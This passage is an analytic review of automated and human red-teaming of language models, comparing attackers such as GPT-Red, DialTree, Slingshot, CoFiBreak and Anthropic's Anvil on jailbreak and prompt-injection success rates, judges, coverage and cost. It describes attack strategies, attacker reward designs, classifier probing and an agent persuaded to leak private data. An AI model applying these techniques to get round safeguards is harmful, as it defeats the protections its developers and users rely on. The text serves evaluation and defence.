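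However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-round attacks and on jailbreaks, and they report no separate success rate for either. The 84% and the 0.05% are results for prompt injection, so they don't show that GPT-Red would beat DialTree or SEMA at drawing out forbidden content in a conversation, or that GPT-5.6 would resist such attackers.

MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is "not great" at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, though human attackers would have few problems with them. The magazine adds that people can still find attacks GPT-Red misses. OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red an attack that a person found and has it look for variations.

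The report is consistent with the paper, but neither compares human testers with GPT-Red in multi-round attacks. OpenAI has good reason to keep human testers for these attacks while its own attacker is weak at them. Models can also do this work, since DialTree and SEMA both trained much smaller ones to carry out multi-round attacks. GPT-Red may be weak at them because little of its training went into conversations, and Wallace and colleagues plan to increase that share.

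## Do several rounds beat one? What the success rates show

GPT-Red is weak at attacks that need a conversation. How much this matters depends on whether conversations can break models that single prompts cannot, and the usual evidence for that is a difference in success rates. *M2S* (2025), for example, reports that human conversations succeeded on over 70% of goals, while automated single prompts had single-digit success rates. But these attacks differ in whether a person or a program ran them as well as in the number of rounds, so the extra rounds may not explain the whole gap.

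Comparisons between automated attackers have similar problems, because an ASR depends on much more than the attacker. Some goals are far easier than others. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), TAP succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 3.0% of goals about intellectual property but 27.6% of goals about child safety. The judge, the score that counts as a failure and the number of attempts also vary between papers. Older targets are easier to break, too. The original TAP paper reported a 90% success rate against GPT-4 in 2023, while Franco measured 11.5% overall for TAP against Opus 4.8, though the goals and judges also differed.

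### The same attackers in a new test

DialTree's designers, Guo and colleagues, reran several rival attackers, and the results show how far an ASR can move. MTSA averaged 63.9% in its own paper. In the reruns, it averaged 25.1% on closed models and 37.9% on open ones. Jailbreak-R1 fell from about 65% to 14.8% on closed models and 15.5% on open ones. Several conditions changed at once:

| | MTSA's own test | Jailbreak-R1's own test | DialTree's reruns |
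|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 200 from AdvBench | From HarmBench | 200 from HarmBench |
| Judge | GPT-4o | HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o |
| What counts as success | Score of 5 out of 5 | Classifier finds a failure | Score of 5 out of 5 |
| Targets | Six, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | Eight, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | Twelve from 2024 and 2025 |

Newer targets explain only part of the drop, because success rates also fell against GPT-4o, which appears in all three tests. MTSA's rate against it fell from 66.5% to 43.5%, and Jailbreak-R1's from 62% to 27%. For MTSA, the judge and the required score were also the same, so the 23-point drop must come from the goals, the settings or chance. MTSA may have trained on some of its AdvBench test goals, which would have raised its original score. That doesn't explain Jailbreak-R1's drop, because its training pool included HarmBench goals and could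 overlap with the rerun as well.

The 150-token limit on most targets' replies probably favoured DialTree, because its attacker was trained against replies of that length, while its rivals were developed under other conditions.

The number of queries per goal also differed between methods. PAIR and TAP sent around 40, Jailbreak-R1 about 4.8 and DialTree about 2.8, although Guo and colleagues describe all their main results as single-attempt rates.

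### Conversations and single prompts side by side

The reruns at least give every attacker the same goals, targets and judge. These are the average success rates, in per cent:

| Attacker | Holds a conversation | Trained to attack | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | No | No | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| TAP | No | No | 18.2 | 26.6 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | No | Yes | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | No | No | 33.8 | 33.3 |
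| ActorAttack | Yes | No | 23.6 | 20.6 |
| X-Teaming | Yes | No | 29.3 | 45.2 |
| MTSA | Yes | Yes | 25.1 | 37.9 |
| DialTree | Yes | Yes | 82.7 | 80.2 |

DialTree had by far the highest success rates, but the other three conversational attackers did not consistently beat those that send single prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-prompt attacker, did better than all three on closed models and better than ActorAttack on open ones. MTSA and Jailbreak-R1 are easier to compare because both are trained attackers with 7 billion parameters. MTSA, which holds conversations, did better than the single-prompt Jailbreak-R1 on nine of the twelve targets, but both almost always failed against Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-20b. MTSA's success rates were also far below DialTree's, which suggests that conversation alone doesn't explain DialTree's success.

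### Later rounds or more tries?

Guo and colleagues also measured how often DialTree's attacks succeed in each round, counting conversations with a reply scoring 5. The share rose from 26.1% in round 1 to 60% in round 4, then levelled off. They don't specify whether the later figures include earlier successes. A running total over all twelve targets should end near DialTree's overall ASR of 81.5%, so the figures probably describe each round separately.

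In that case, the attacker's later messages work better than its first. The rise is more impressive if each conversation stops at the first success, because the harder goals are the ones left in round 4. If conversations continue after a success, the rise is less impressive, since a target that has already complied may keep complying.

But a five-round conversation also gives the attacker five chances. Suppose it sent five separate opening messages instead, each with an independent 26.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be

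1 − (1 − 0.261)⁵ = 1 − 0.739⁵ ≈ 78%

That is almost DialTree's overall rate. An attacker that stopped at its first success would need about 3.0 prompts per goal on average, close to the 2.8 messages that DialTree used. By this calculation, holding a conversation has almost no advantage over repeated single-prompt attempts.

However, 78% is an upper bound on what five such openings could achieve. The calculation assumes that every goal is equally hard, but repeated attempts mostly help with goals of medium difficulty. If the opening worked 50% of the time on half the goals and 2.2% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 26.1%, but five attempts would succeed on 97% of the easier goals and 11% of the harder ones, or 54% overall. If the opening always worked on 26.1% of goals and never on the rest, more attempts wouldn't help.

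Other results in the same paper suggest how large this effect is. Averaged over four targets, ActorAttack succeeded on 22.6% of goals with one attempt and 45.1% with five. Five independent attempts on equally hard goals would have reached 72%. If five attempts also doubled the success rate of DialTree's openings, that rate would be about 52%, well short of 81.5%.

The 26.1% itself may be too low, though, because DialTree's first message is written to open a conversation. In one published example, the attacker begins by asking for general writing advice, gets a harmless answer and succeeds only in round 4. Training rewards a success in any round, so the attacker has little reason to make its opening work alone. An attacker trained on the same goals to write single prompts might succeed more often on its first try. (Jailbreak-R1 did worse in these tests, but its training was different.)

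Comparing the DialTree attackers trained with different round limits doesn't settle whether several rounds beat one. The one-round attacker did worse than the five-round one, but it sent one prompt per goal, while the five-round attacker could send up to five.

### Is a conversation just repeated sampling?

In *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues argue that repeated sampling may explain most of the success of multi-round jailbreaks, according to a summary by Novikova and colleagues. If so, a developer could get similar results by sending many single prompts.

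A conversation gives an attacker more queries, feedback from the target's replies, and a history in the target's context that later prompts can build on. Only the history requires a conversation, since PAIR uses feedback without one. To show that rounds themselves help, an experiment has to separate the effect of this history from the effects of extra queries and feedback.

Novikova and colleagues respond to the resampling argument with results from R³, their attacker, which retains failed messages after deleting them from the target's history. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, R³ succeeded more often with one attempt than any rival did with five. They write that this held for four of the six targets, but their results table supports only three.

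This shows that more queries alone don't explain R³'s lead, but all the rivals were multi-round attackers too. The experiments that removed R³'s memory of failures are also evidence that feedback helps, not that a shared history does. R³ deleted about half of its exchanges from the target's history. Between 68% and 94% of its multi-round conversations used every allowed retry, and Novikova and colleagues describe the system as limited rejection sampling with memory. They leave a comparison with repeated single prompts to future work.

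*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of search budgets more systematically. It rebuilt five multi-round attacks, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, from interchangeable parts and gave them the same limits on rounds, retries, target queries and sampled strategies. With equal limits, some attacks lost much of their advantage, and the ranking changed. Changing the judge also changed the attacks' measured success.

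With budget and judge fixed, most of the remaining difference came from how the attacker wrote its messages. Rules for rewriting a failed message or deciding when to retry made a moderate difference. Zhang and colleagues found that sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could do about as well as elaborate methods for inventing new ones, if the attacker wrote good messages and had good rules for when to retry. This fits the resampling argument but doesn't test it directly, because all five attacks involve conversations.

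### Slingshot's short instructions

Another kind of evidence comes from a trained attacker that can choose whether to send one message or several. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) trained such an attacker, Slingshot, in a simulated setting where it talks to an AI agent that can use tools such as email and banking. Slingshot has no tools of its own, so it has to persuade the agent to do something the agent would normally refuse, such as sending out private data.

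Slingshot could hold a conversation up to a set limit and learned without any examples of successful attacks. Nellessen and Kachman found that its attacks tended to become short, instruction-like messages instead of persuasion over several rounds. On very difficult tasks held out of training, it succeeded 67.0% of the time against an agent based on Qwen2.5 32B, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. On the tasks it could solve, it succeeded after an average of 1.3 attempts, down from 52.3. The attacks also worked on other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they succeeded 56.0% of the time.

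So an attacker that is free to use several rounds won't necessarily learn to need them. But Slingshot's reward may have pushed it towards short attacks:

*R* = (*R*_success + *R*_shape) · *P*_quit · *P*_refusal · *P*_gibberish

Here *R*_success is 1 if the agent carries out the forbidden action, and *R*_shape is a model's rating of how coherent the attacker's strategy is. *P*_refusal halves the reward if the agent refuses at any point in the conversation, and *P*_quit cuts it to 40% if the agent ends the conversation. An attacker that tests the agent's limits, is refused and then finds a way around the refusal therefore gets half the reward of one that succeeds without being refused. DialTree's reward has no such penalty.

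The task is different too. An agent has to act on outside messages to do its job, so a short instruction may work on it even if the same approach would not get forbidden text from a chatbot. Nellessen and Kachman limit their finding to their own setting.

### How much depends on the judge

Slingshot's success rate is unusually reliable because software can check whether the agent used the forbidden tool, while most chatbot experiments need a judge to interpret text.

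Guo and colleagues checked DialTree's judge, GPT-4o, against three of the paper's authors. Each author rated 132 replies from 30 randomly chosen conversations on the same scale of 1 to 5. Agreement between the authors and GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.747. Kappa removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters would agree on 40% of replies by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.747 would mean that they agreed on about 85%. That is substantial agreement, but the ASR depends only on whether a reply gets a 5, and the paper doesn't report agreement on that decision separately. It also doesn't compare the accuracy of GPT-4o, the judge, on conversations and on single prompts. If GPT-4o made more mistakes on one than on the other, that would bias the comparison between them.

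Franco's study shows more clearly how much judges matter. In June 2026, Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on 7,826 goals in ten categories. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks. Three models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, and the study counted a success if at least two judged the reply harmful.

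Franco's revision of the study (2026) replaced these judges with five newer ones and required four of them to agree. One of the original judges had accepted 99% to 100% of the replies it reviewed, so in practice a reply needed only one of the other two votes. The table shows success rates in per cent under both panels. PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) rewrites a request once using a persuasion technique, and h4rm3l disguises the request with fixed methods such as encoding.

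| Attack | Opus 4.8, three judges | Opus 4.8, five judges | Fable 5, three judges | Fable 5, five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 11.51 | 8.52 | 6.10 | 5.02 |
| PAIR (partial test) | 7.98 | 7.66 | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| PAP | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| h4rm3l | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The new panel of judges rejected about a quarter of TAP's earlier successes against Opus 4.8. PAIR's success rate against Fable 5 rose slightly, because the new judges counted some replies as successes that the old ones had rejected.

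The number of votes required matters even more. With TAP and PAP combined, the ASR against Opus 4.8 is 10.39% if one of the five judges is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree. The threshold can also change which model looks safer. Fable 5.1, which Franco added in the revision, has a lower ASR than Opus 4.8 when one or two votes are enough and a higher one when three or more are needed. Franco hasn't had people check the verdicts at scale, and the panel only judges replies that a first automatic scorer has flagged, so it can't correct that scorer's misses.

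All of these attacks, even TAP and PAIR, send the target separate prompts rather than holding a conversation. The results therefore show what an attacker can achieve by retrying with feedback, which is far more than fixed disguises achieve against these models. The budgets were unequal, since PAIR could send up to 96 prompts per goal and PAP relied on a single rewrite. But even with six tries at each goal, h4rm3l succeeded on at most 1.1% of goals against Opus 4.8, assuming each of its 85 successes came on a different goal.

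Feedback explains only some of TAP's success. Against Fable 5, 247 of TAP's 477 successes under the original panel came at the first of three steps. If that step is the first level of the search tree, the attacker had not yet read a reply, so about half the successes came from writing several different prompts.

Refusals also complicate the comparison between models. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the TAP and PAP attacks, while Opus 4.8 did so for only 9%. Among the TAP attacks that got a response, 9.7% succeeded against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8.

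### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair test of rounds needs three attackers that differ only in what they and the target remember:

| Attacker | Reads earlier replies | Target remembers earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated single prompts | No | No |
| Single prompts with feedback | Yes | No |
| Conversation | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first two would show how much feedback helps, and comparing the last two would show how much a shared history helps. All three should start from the same model and train on the same goals with the same number of target queries. Each should learn its own format, because otherwise the single-prompt attackers would send messages meant to open a conversation. Each should also be trained several times, since DialTree's results varied from run to run.

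The test goals should be new to all three attackers, and the target should keep the same version, instructions and reply limit. Each attacker should have the same query budget, and queries it later deletes should still count. Reporting the ASR after each query would show whether conversations find failures that single prompts miss or only find the same failures sooner.

The judge should apply the same standard to all three attackers without knowing which one it is grading. It should assess both individual replies and everything the target has revealed so far, because an attacker in a conversation may collect a forbidden answer in pieces, none of which would score a 5. It should do the same for the attackers that send separate prompts.

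Even a smaller version of this test would be useful. Guo and colleagues could give DialTree's one-round attacker five attempts at each goal and compare it with the five-round attacker given one attempt.

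## Human testers and automated attackers: coverage and cost

Even a fair test of conversations against single prompts would compare only automated attackers. Developers also have to decide how much testing to leave to people, which depends on what human testers and automated attackers each find and how much each finding costs.

### People against six automated attacks

Human testers once far outperformed automated attackers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence against jailbreaks, on 240 goals from HarmBench. The human testers worked for the data company Scale AI, and most had tested at least three leading models before release. They used a chat window and had up to 30 minutes per goal. If a tester succeeded only partly, a second tester started again without seeing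 the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, another tester tried again, and GPT-4o checked the successes that reviewers approved.

Li and colleagues compared human testers with six automated attacks, including PAIR and GCG, all limited to single prompts. They counted a goal as an automated success if any of the six attacks achieved it. The human success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher on the three defences with open code. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of goals, while its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks in their own tests.

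Part of the human testers' lead may come from conversation, since 91.6% of their successes took more than one round. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo because its code was not yet available. They warn against treating this as a one-to-one comparison and note that human testing costs orders of magnitude more. DialTree and SEMA have since combined conversation with training, so the size of the human lead is mainly of historical interest.

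Another finding, which may have held up better, is that CYGNET resisted automated attacks more successfully than a defence called RR, but people broke CYGNET more often than they broke RR. A developer choosing between them by automated ASR would have picked the one that people found easier to break. People also did better than the automated attacks on some kinds of goal, such as harassment and bullying.

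### Anvil

Two years later, Anthropic reported the opposite result. The company had relied on contractors and on public tests such as the one described in HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, which used a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would match the several hundred participants in its bug bounty combined at finding jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. It met this goal on 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

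Anthropic presented the system, Anvil, in November. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西), Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, and each session adapts its messages to the target's replies. The report mentions no special training for attack. It attributes Anvil's results mainly to Claude's general reasoning and its ability to work as an agent. Anvil usually succeeded more often with a stronger Claude model. Anvil is therefore closer to GOAT than to DialTree.

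Anthropic compared Anvil with people in three areas:

| Test | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: 24 pairs of question and safety classifier | Best submission tied in one pair, less severe in 23 | More severe jailbreak in 23 pairs, tied in one |
| Cyberattacks: 24 pairs of task and model | 11 successes claimed in 22 pairs tried | 24 successes |
| Leaks of a model's hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

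In one of the biology bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic says its automated system took 24 to 48 hours on the same questions. Anthropic designed and judged this comparison itself, and OpenAI did the same for the comparison in which it reported 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people.

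The figure of 435 requests against 102,200 is less informative than it looks, because it compares only the first success on each side, which depends partly on luck. The human experts also probably used scripts rather than typing each request. They took just over 27 hours to find their first leak, and if they sent all 102,200 requests in that time, they averaged about 63 a minute. A more reliable comparison is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first success. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally severe.

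The result of the cyber test depends on what counts as a success. The outside experts claimed 11 successes, but Anthropic found that in nine of them the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards or none. Anthropic counts a success only if the protected model carries out every step itself, which leaves two human successes. That rule is sensible for testing one model's safeguards, but a real attacker can combine models.

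Anvil also has advantages that an outsider lacks. It can probe the scores that the target's safety classifier assigns, which Anthropic's previous automated system could not do. On a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks and the older system completed 75, though Anvil also had better tools for exploring strategies. Anvil also needs an attacker model without the usual safeguards. When those safeguards were on, they blocked 97% of its sessions, most of them at the first request.

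### Wording, strategy and harm

A high success rate doesn't measure coverage, which is how much of the range of possible failures a campaign has reached. Coverage can refer to the attacks' wording, their strategies or the harms they bring out. In the codeword test, "tell me the codeword" and "reveal your password" differ in wording but use the same strategy, a blunt demand. Asking about the word's meaning is a different strategy. All three attacks lead to the same harm, a leaked codeword. Revealing another user's messages would be a different harm.

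Self-BLEU is a common measure of wording. It builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation based on the share of short word sequences in one text that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU treats each attack as the text and all the other attacks as the references, then averages the scores:

Self-BLEU = average over *i* of BLEU(attack *i*, all other attacks)

For example, "tell me the codeword now" contains four two-word sequences. Two of them, "tell me" and "me the", also occur in "tell me the secret word now", so the overlap is 50%. "Please reveal your password" shares no two-word sequence with either. The full score usually combines sequences of one to four words and penalises short texts. A low Self-BLEU means varied wording, so testers often report 1 − Self-BLEU as the diversity score.

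An attacker can raise that score by paraphrasing one message a hundred times. Embedding distance, usually 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, is harder to raise this way because paraphrases have similar embeddings. But it depends strongly on the subject of an attack. *CoFiBreak* measured this for 50 AdvBench goals and two lists of strategies. With one list and one embedding model, the average similarities were as follows.

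| Pair of attacks | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same goal, same strategy | 0.717 |
| Same goal, different strategy | 0.649 |
| Different goal, same strategy | 0.347 |

Changing the goal lowered similarity by 0.370, more than five times as much as changing the strategy, which lowered it by 0.068. An attacker can therefore look diverse when it uses the same strategy for many goals.

Both measures can also rise while the harms stay the same, because they are calculated only from the attacker's messages. If the attacker puts its demand for the codeword into a story about a harbour, then into one about a hospital, the wording and the embeddings both change, but the target may leak the same word each time. To measure coverage of harms, testers have to sort the target's replies by what it revealed or did and how serious that was. The list of goals limits this coverage, since even an attacker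 that succeeds on all of HarmBench has covered only the harms in HarmBench.

### People knew more strategies than Anvil

Anthropic's researchers compared the strategies in samples of human and Anvil attacks from the biology tests. They had Claude describe each attack and sort the descriptions into 54 strategies. People and Anvil both used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. People covered 48 strategies in total (89%) and Anvil covered 36 (67%), even though Anvil found the more severe jailbreaks.

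Anvil was better than people at carrying out strategies. Its attacks had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. The median score was 0.65 for the strategies that only Anvil used and 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. Those 18 may be weak strategies, or people may have executed them badly. Anvil's lead on the shared strategies makes the second explanation plausible. Researchers could test it by giving Anvil the 18 strategies to start from.

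Either side's strategy count would probably rise with a larger sample of its attacks. Claude also sorted the attacks and is Anvil's attacker, so it might draw finer or coarser distinctions among attacks that resemble its own.

### Rewarding neglected strategies

*CoFiBreak* is an attempt to widen the strategy coverage of a trained attacker. Like SEMA, its attacker writes a whole series of messages in advance and trains against Llama 3.1 8B. During training, a judge model labels the strategies in each message. The attacker then gets a higher reward for strategies that are rare among its other attacks on the same goal:

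*R*ᵢ = −Σₖ *p*ᵢₖ log *p̄*ₖ − 0.3 *H*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢₖ is the share of strategy *k* in conversation *i*, and *p̄*ₖ is its average share in the group. *H*ᵢ measures how evenly the conversation mixes strategies and is zero if it uses only one.

Suppose role play makes up 80% of the strategies in a group and splitting the goal into smaller questions makes up 20%. A conversation that uses only role play gets a reward of −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22, and one that uses only smaller questions gets −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. An even mix gets about 0.71, which is the average of those two rewards minus a mixing penalty of 0.21. This reward therefore encourages the attacker to try the less common strategy. A second reward encourages varied content within a strategy.

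An attack gets these extra rewards only if it is effective enough. Lowering that threshold to zero raised diversity from 0.259 to 0.321 but reduced single-attempt ASR from 66.7% to 41.3%, because the attacker learned to earn the rewards with diverse but ineffective attacks. The comparison used only 30 goals, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

To compare coverage fairly, the researchers used a list of 397 detailed strategies that had played no part in the reward. An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new strategy, so they counted the distinct strategies each attacker had used after the same number of successful attacks, averaged over 80 random orderings of those attacks. Ecologists use the same method to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. By this count, *CoFiBreak* used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, its closest rival,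 against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The three models had different weaknesses. Fictional settings were the most common successful strategy against GPT-5 mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions succeeded more often against Claude and Gemini. An attacker that relies on a single strategy could make one of these models look much safer than it is.

The wider range also seems to have helped against a strong target. With ten attempts per AdvBench goal, *CoFiBreak* succeeded on 71.0% of goals against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 36.0% for Crescendo and 24.4% for SEMA. But against GPT-5 mini, SEMA succeeded on 26.9% of the same goals and *CoFiBreak* on 20.0%. A high diversity score did not always mean a high success rate. TROJail, another trained attacker, scored slightly higher than *CoFiBreak* on diversity on HarmBench, but succeeded on only 15.1% of those goals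 against Claude, compared with 52.8% for *CoFiBreak*.

All of these attackers worked from the same fixed goals, so *CoFiBreak* found more ways to reach known harms but could not find harms that nobody had listed.

### The cost of a distinct failure

The price of one attack matters less to a developer than the price of a new failure that somebody has confirmed. A simple formula is

cost per failure = (*T*/*n* + *Q* + *J* + *H*) / *F*

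*T* is the cost of training the attacker and *n* is the number of test campaigns that use it. *Q* is the cost of running the attacker and querying the target in one campaign, *J* is the cost of automated judging, and *H* is the cost of human review. *F* is the number of failures left after reviewers remove duplicates and false alarms.

In a human campaign, the cost of testers' time replaces the cost of training and queries. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 430 hours spent on Anthropic's biology bounty were worth $43,000. Excluding the cost of review, that is $43,000 for the one high-severity jailbreak, or $10,750 for each of the four questions on which testers found anything. Bounties usually pay for results rather than hours, so Anthropic may have paid a very different amount.

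The same hourly rate gives a far lower price per success for Scale AI's 2024 study. Against CYGNET, people succeeded on about 169 of 240 goals, taking 16.5 minutes on average. If every failed goal took a full half-hour, the total was about 82 hours, or $49 per success. Most of the difference between $49 and $43,000 presumably comes from the targets and from how severe a jailbreak had to be to count. Price per success is therefore a poor measure of a tester unless the target and the standard of success stay the same.

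For a trained attacker, SEMA's published training run is a useful starting point. It took 64 GPU-hours and $19 in evaluator fees. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $3 and the developer uses the attacker in ten campaigns. Each campaign has 200 goals, with ten attempts per goal and seven messages per attempt, and the judge flags 300 conversations. The other prices in this example are also assumptions:

| Item | Calculation | Cost per campaign |
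|---|---|---|
| Training | ($192 + $19) / 10 | $21 |
| Queries | 14,000 at $0.01 | $140 |
| Automated judging | 2,000 conversations at $0.01 | $20 |
| Human review | 300 conversations, 10 minutes each at $100 an hour | $5,000 |
| Total | | $5,181 |

If reviewers confirm 60 distinct failures, each costs about $86. Human review makes up 97% of the total, and charging the whole training run to one campaign would raise the cost per failure only to about $90. Duplicates would raise it far more, to $345 if the 300 conversations contained only 15 distinct failures.

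Automated searches for software bugs already produce more findings than people can review. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI models to find security flaws in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and that the company called its human capacity to validate findings a bottleneck. Of the 7,349 entries in its public register in November, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Jailbreaks differ from software flaws, but an attacker model that repeats one trick would also fill a developer's queue with duplicates.

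### What query counts leave out

The query counts from the DialTree experiments don't reflect how often the queries led to a success. Dividing each attacker's average count by its ASR on closed models gives a rough number of queries per success, assuming that the averages also hold for those models.

| Attacker | Queries per goal | ASR on closed models | Queries per successful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
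| PAIR | About 40 | 12.8% | About 313 |
| TAP | About 40 | 18.2% | About 220 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 4.8 | 14.8% | About 32 |
| DialTree | 2.8 | 82.7% | About 3.4 |

These figures omit training, which PAIR and TAP don't need. DialTree's attacker could write up to 340 messages for each of its 500 training goals, so one pass through the goals could require 170,000 replies from the training target. DialTree saves about 37 queries per goal compared with PAIR, so it would have to attack roughly 4,600 goals to save that many. The financial comparison is much better for DialTree, because its training target was a small open model and the later queries may go to an expensive commercial one. Such counts also omit the cost of designing the system and of failed training runs.

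On HarmBench, GOAT processed about 84,000 tokens over 20 model calls to produce one attack, and Crescendo about 27,000 tokens over 11 calls. *CoFiBreak* needed 666 tokens from a model on a local GPU. Part of this gap arises because GOAT and Crescendo adapt their messages to the target's replies, so their counts include the conversation with the target, while *CoFiBreak*'s count excludes sending its finished messages. Training *CoFiBreak* costs about $24 in fees for outside models, plus computing time.

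Query counts also help measure defences. Anthropic counted how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak of hidden reasoning. Newer safety classifiers raised the number from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. An ASR measured with a high query limit might have been close to 100% both before and after, hiding the improvement.

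### What people still supply

An automated attacker usually pursues the goals it is given. Anvil's biology test used the same eight questions as the human bounty, so its success doesn't show how well it would find dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. A model can write new goals, as in OpenAI's 2024 method, but that method started from a few examples or from human testers' earlier attacks. People also have to decide which goals are worth a campaign.

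Humans also have to judge severity. An ASR counts a vague answer and a complete set of instructions equally if both pass the judge's threshold. Anthropic has proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks but acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. Without a common standard, two developers could reasonably disagree about whether a campaign found one serious failure or ten minor ones, which would change the cost per failure tenfold.

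Automated graders can do much of the scoring, but people have to check them. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends comparing the graders' scores with those of human experts. It also wants experts in each field to identify realistic risks and define appropriate answers.

Expert knowledge matters most where a wrong answer can sound convincing. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had people try to recover biological knowledge that unlearning was supposed to have removed from a model. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit and ended the test after 240 hours of work on 43 questions. At $100 an hour, that comes to $558 per answer even if the testers recovered all 43. They still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points,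 but did worse than in any of the HarmBench tests.

Claude may know enough biology to write the attacks that the testers found difficult, which could partly explain Anvil's results. Checking the answers is a separate task, which Li and colleagues did by hand for biology because their automatic judge's instructions weren't suited to this kind of technical information.
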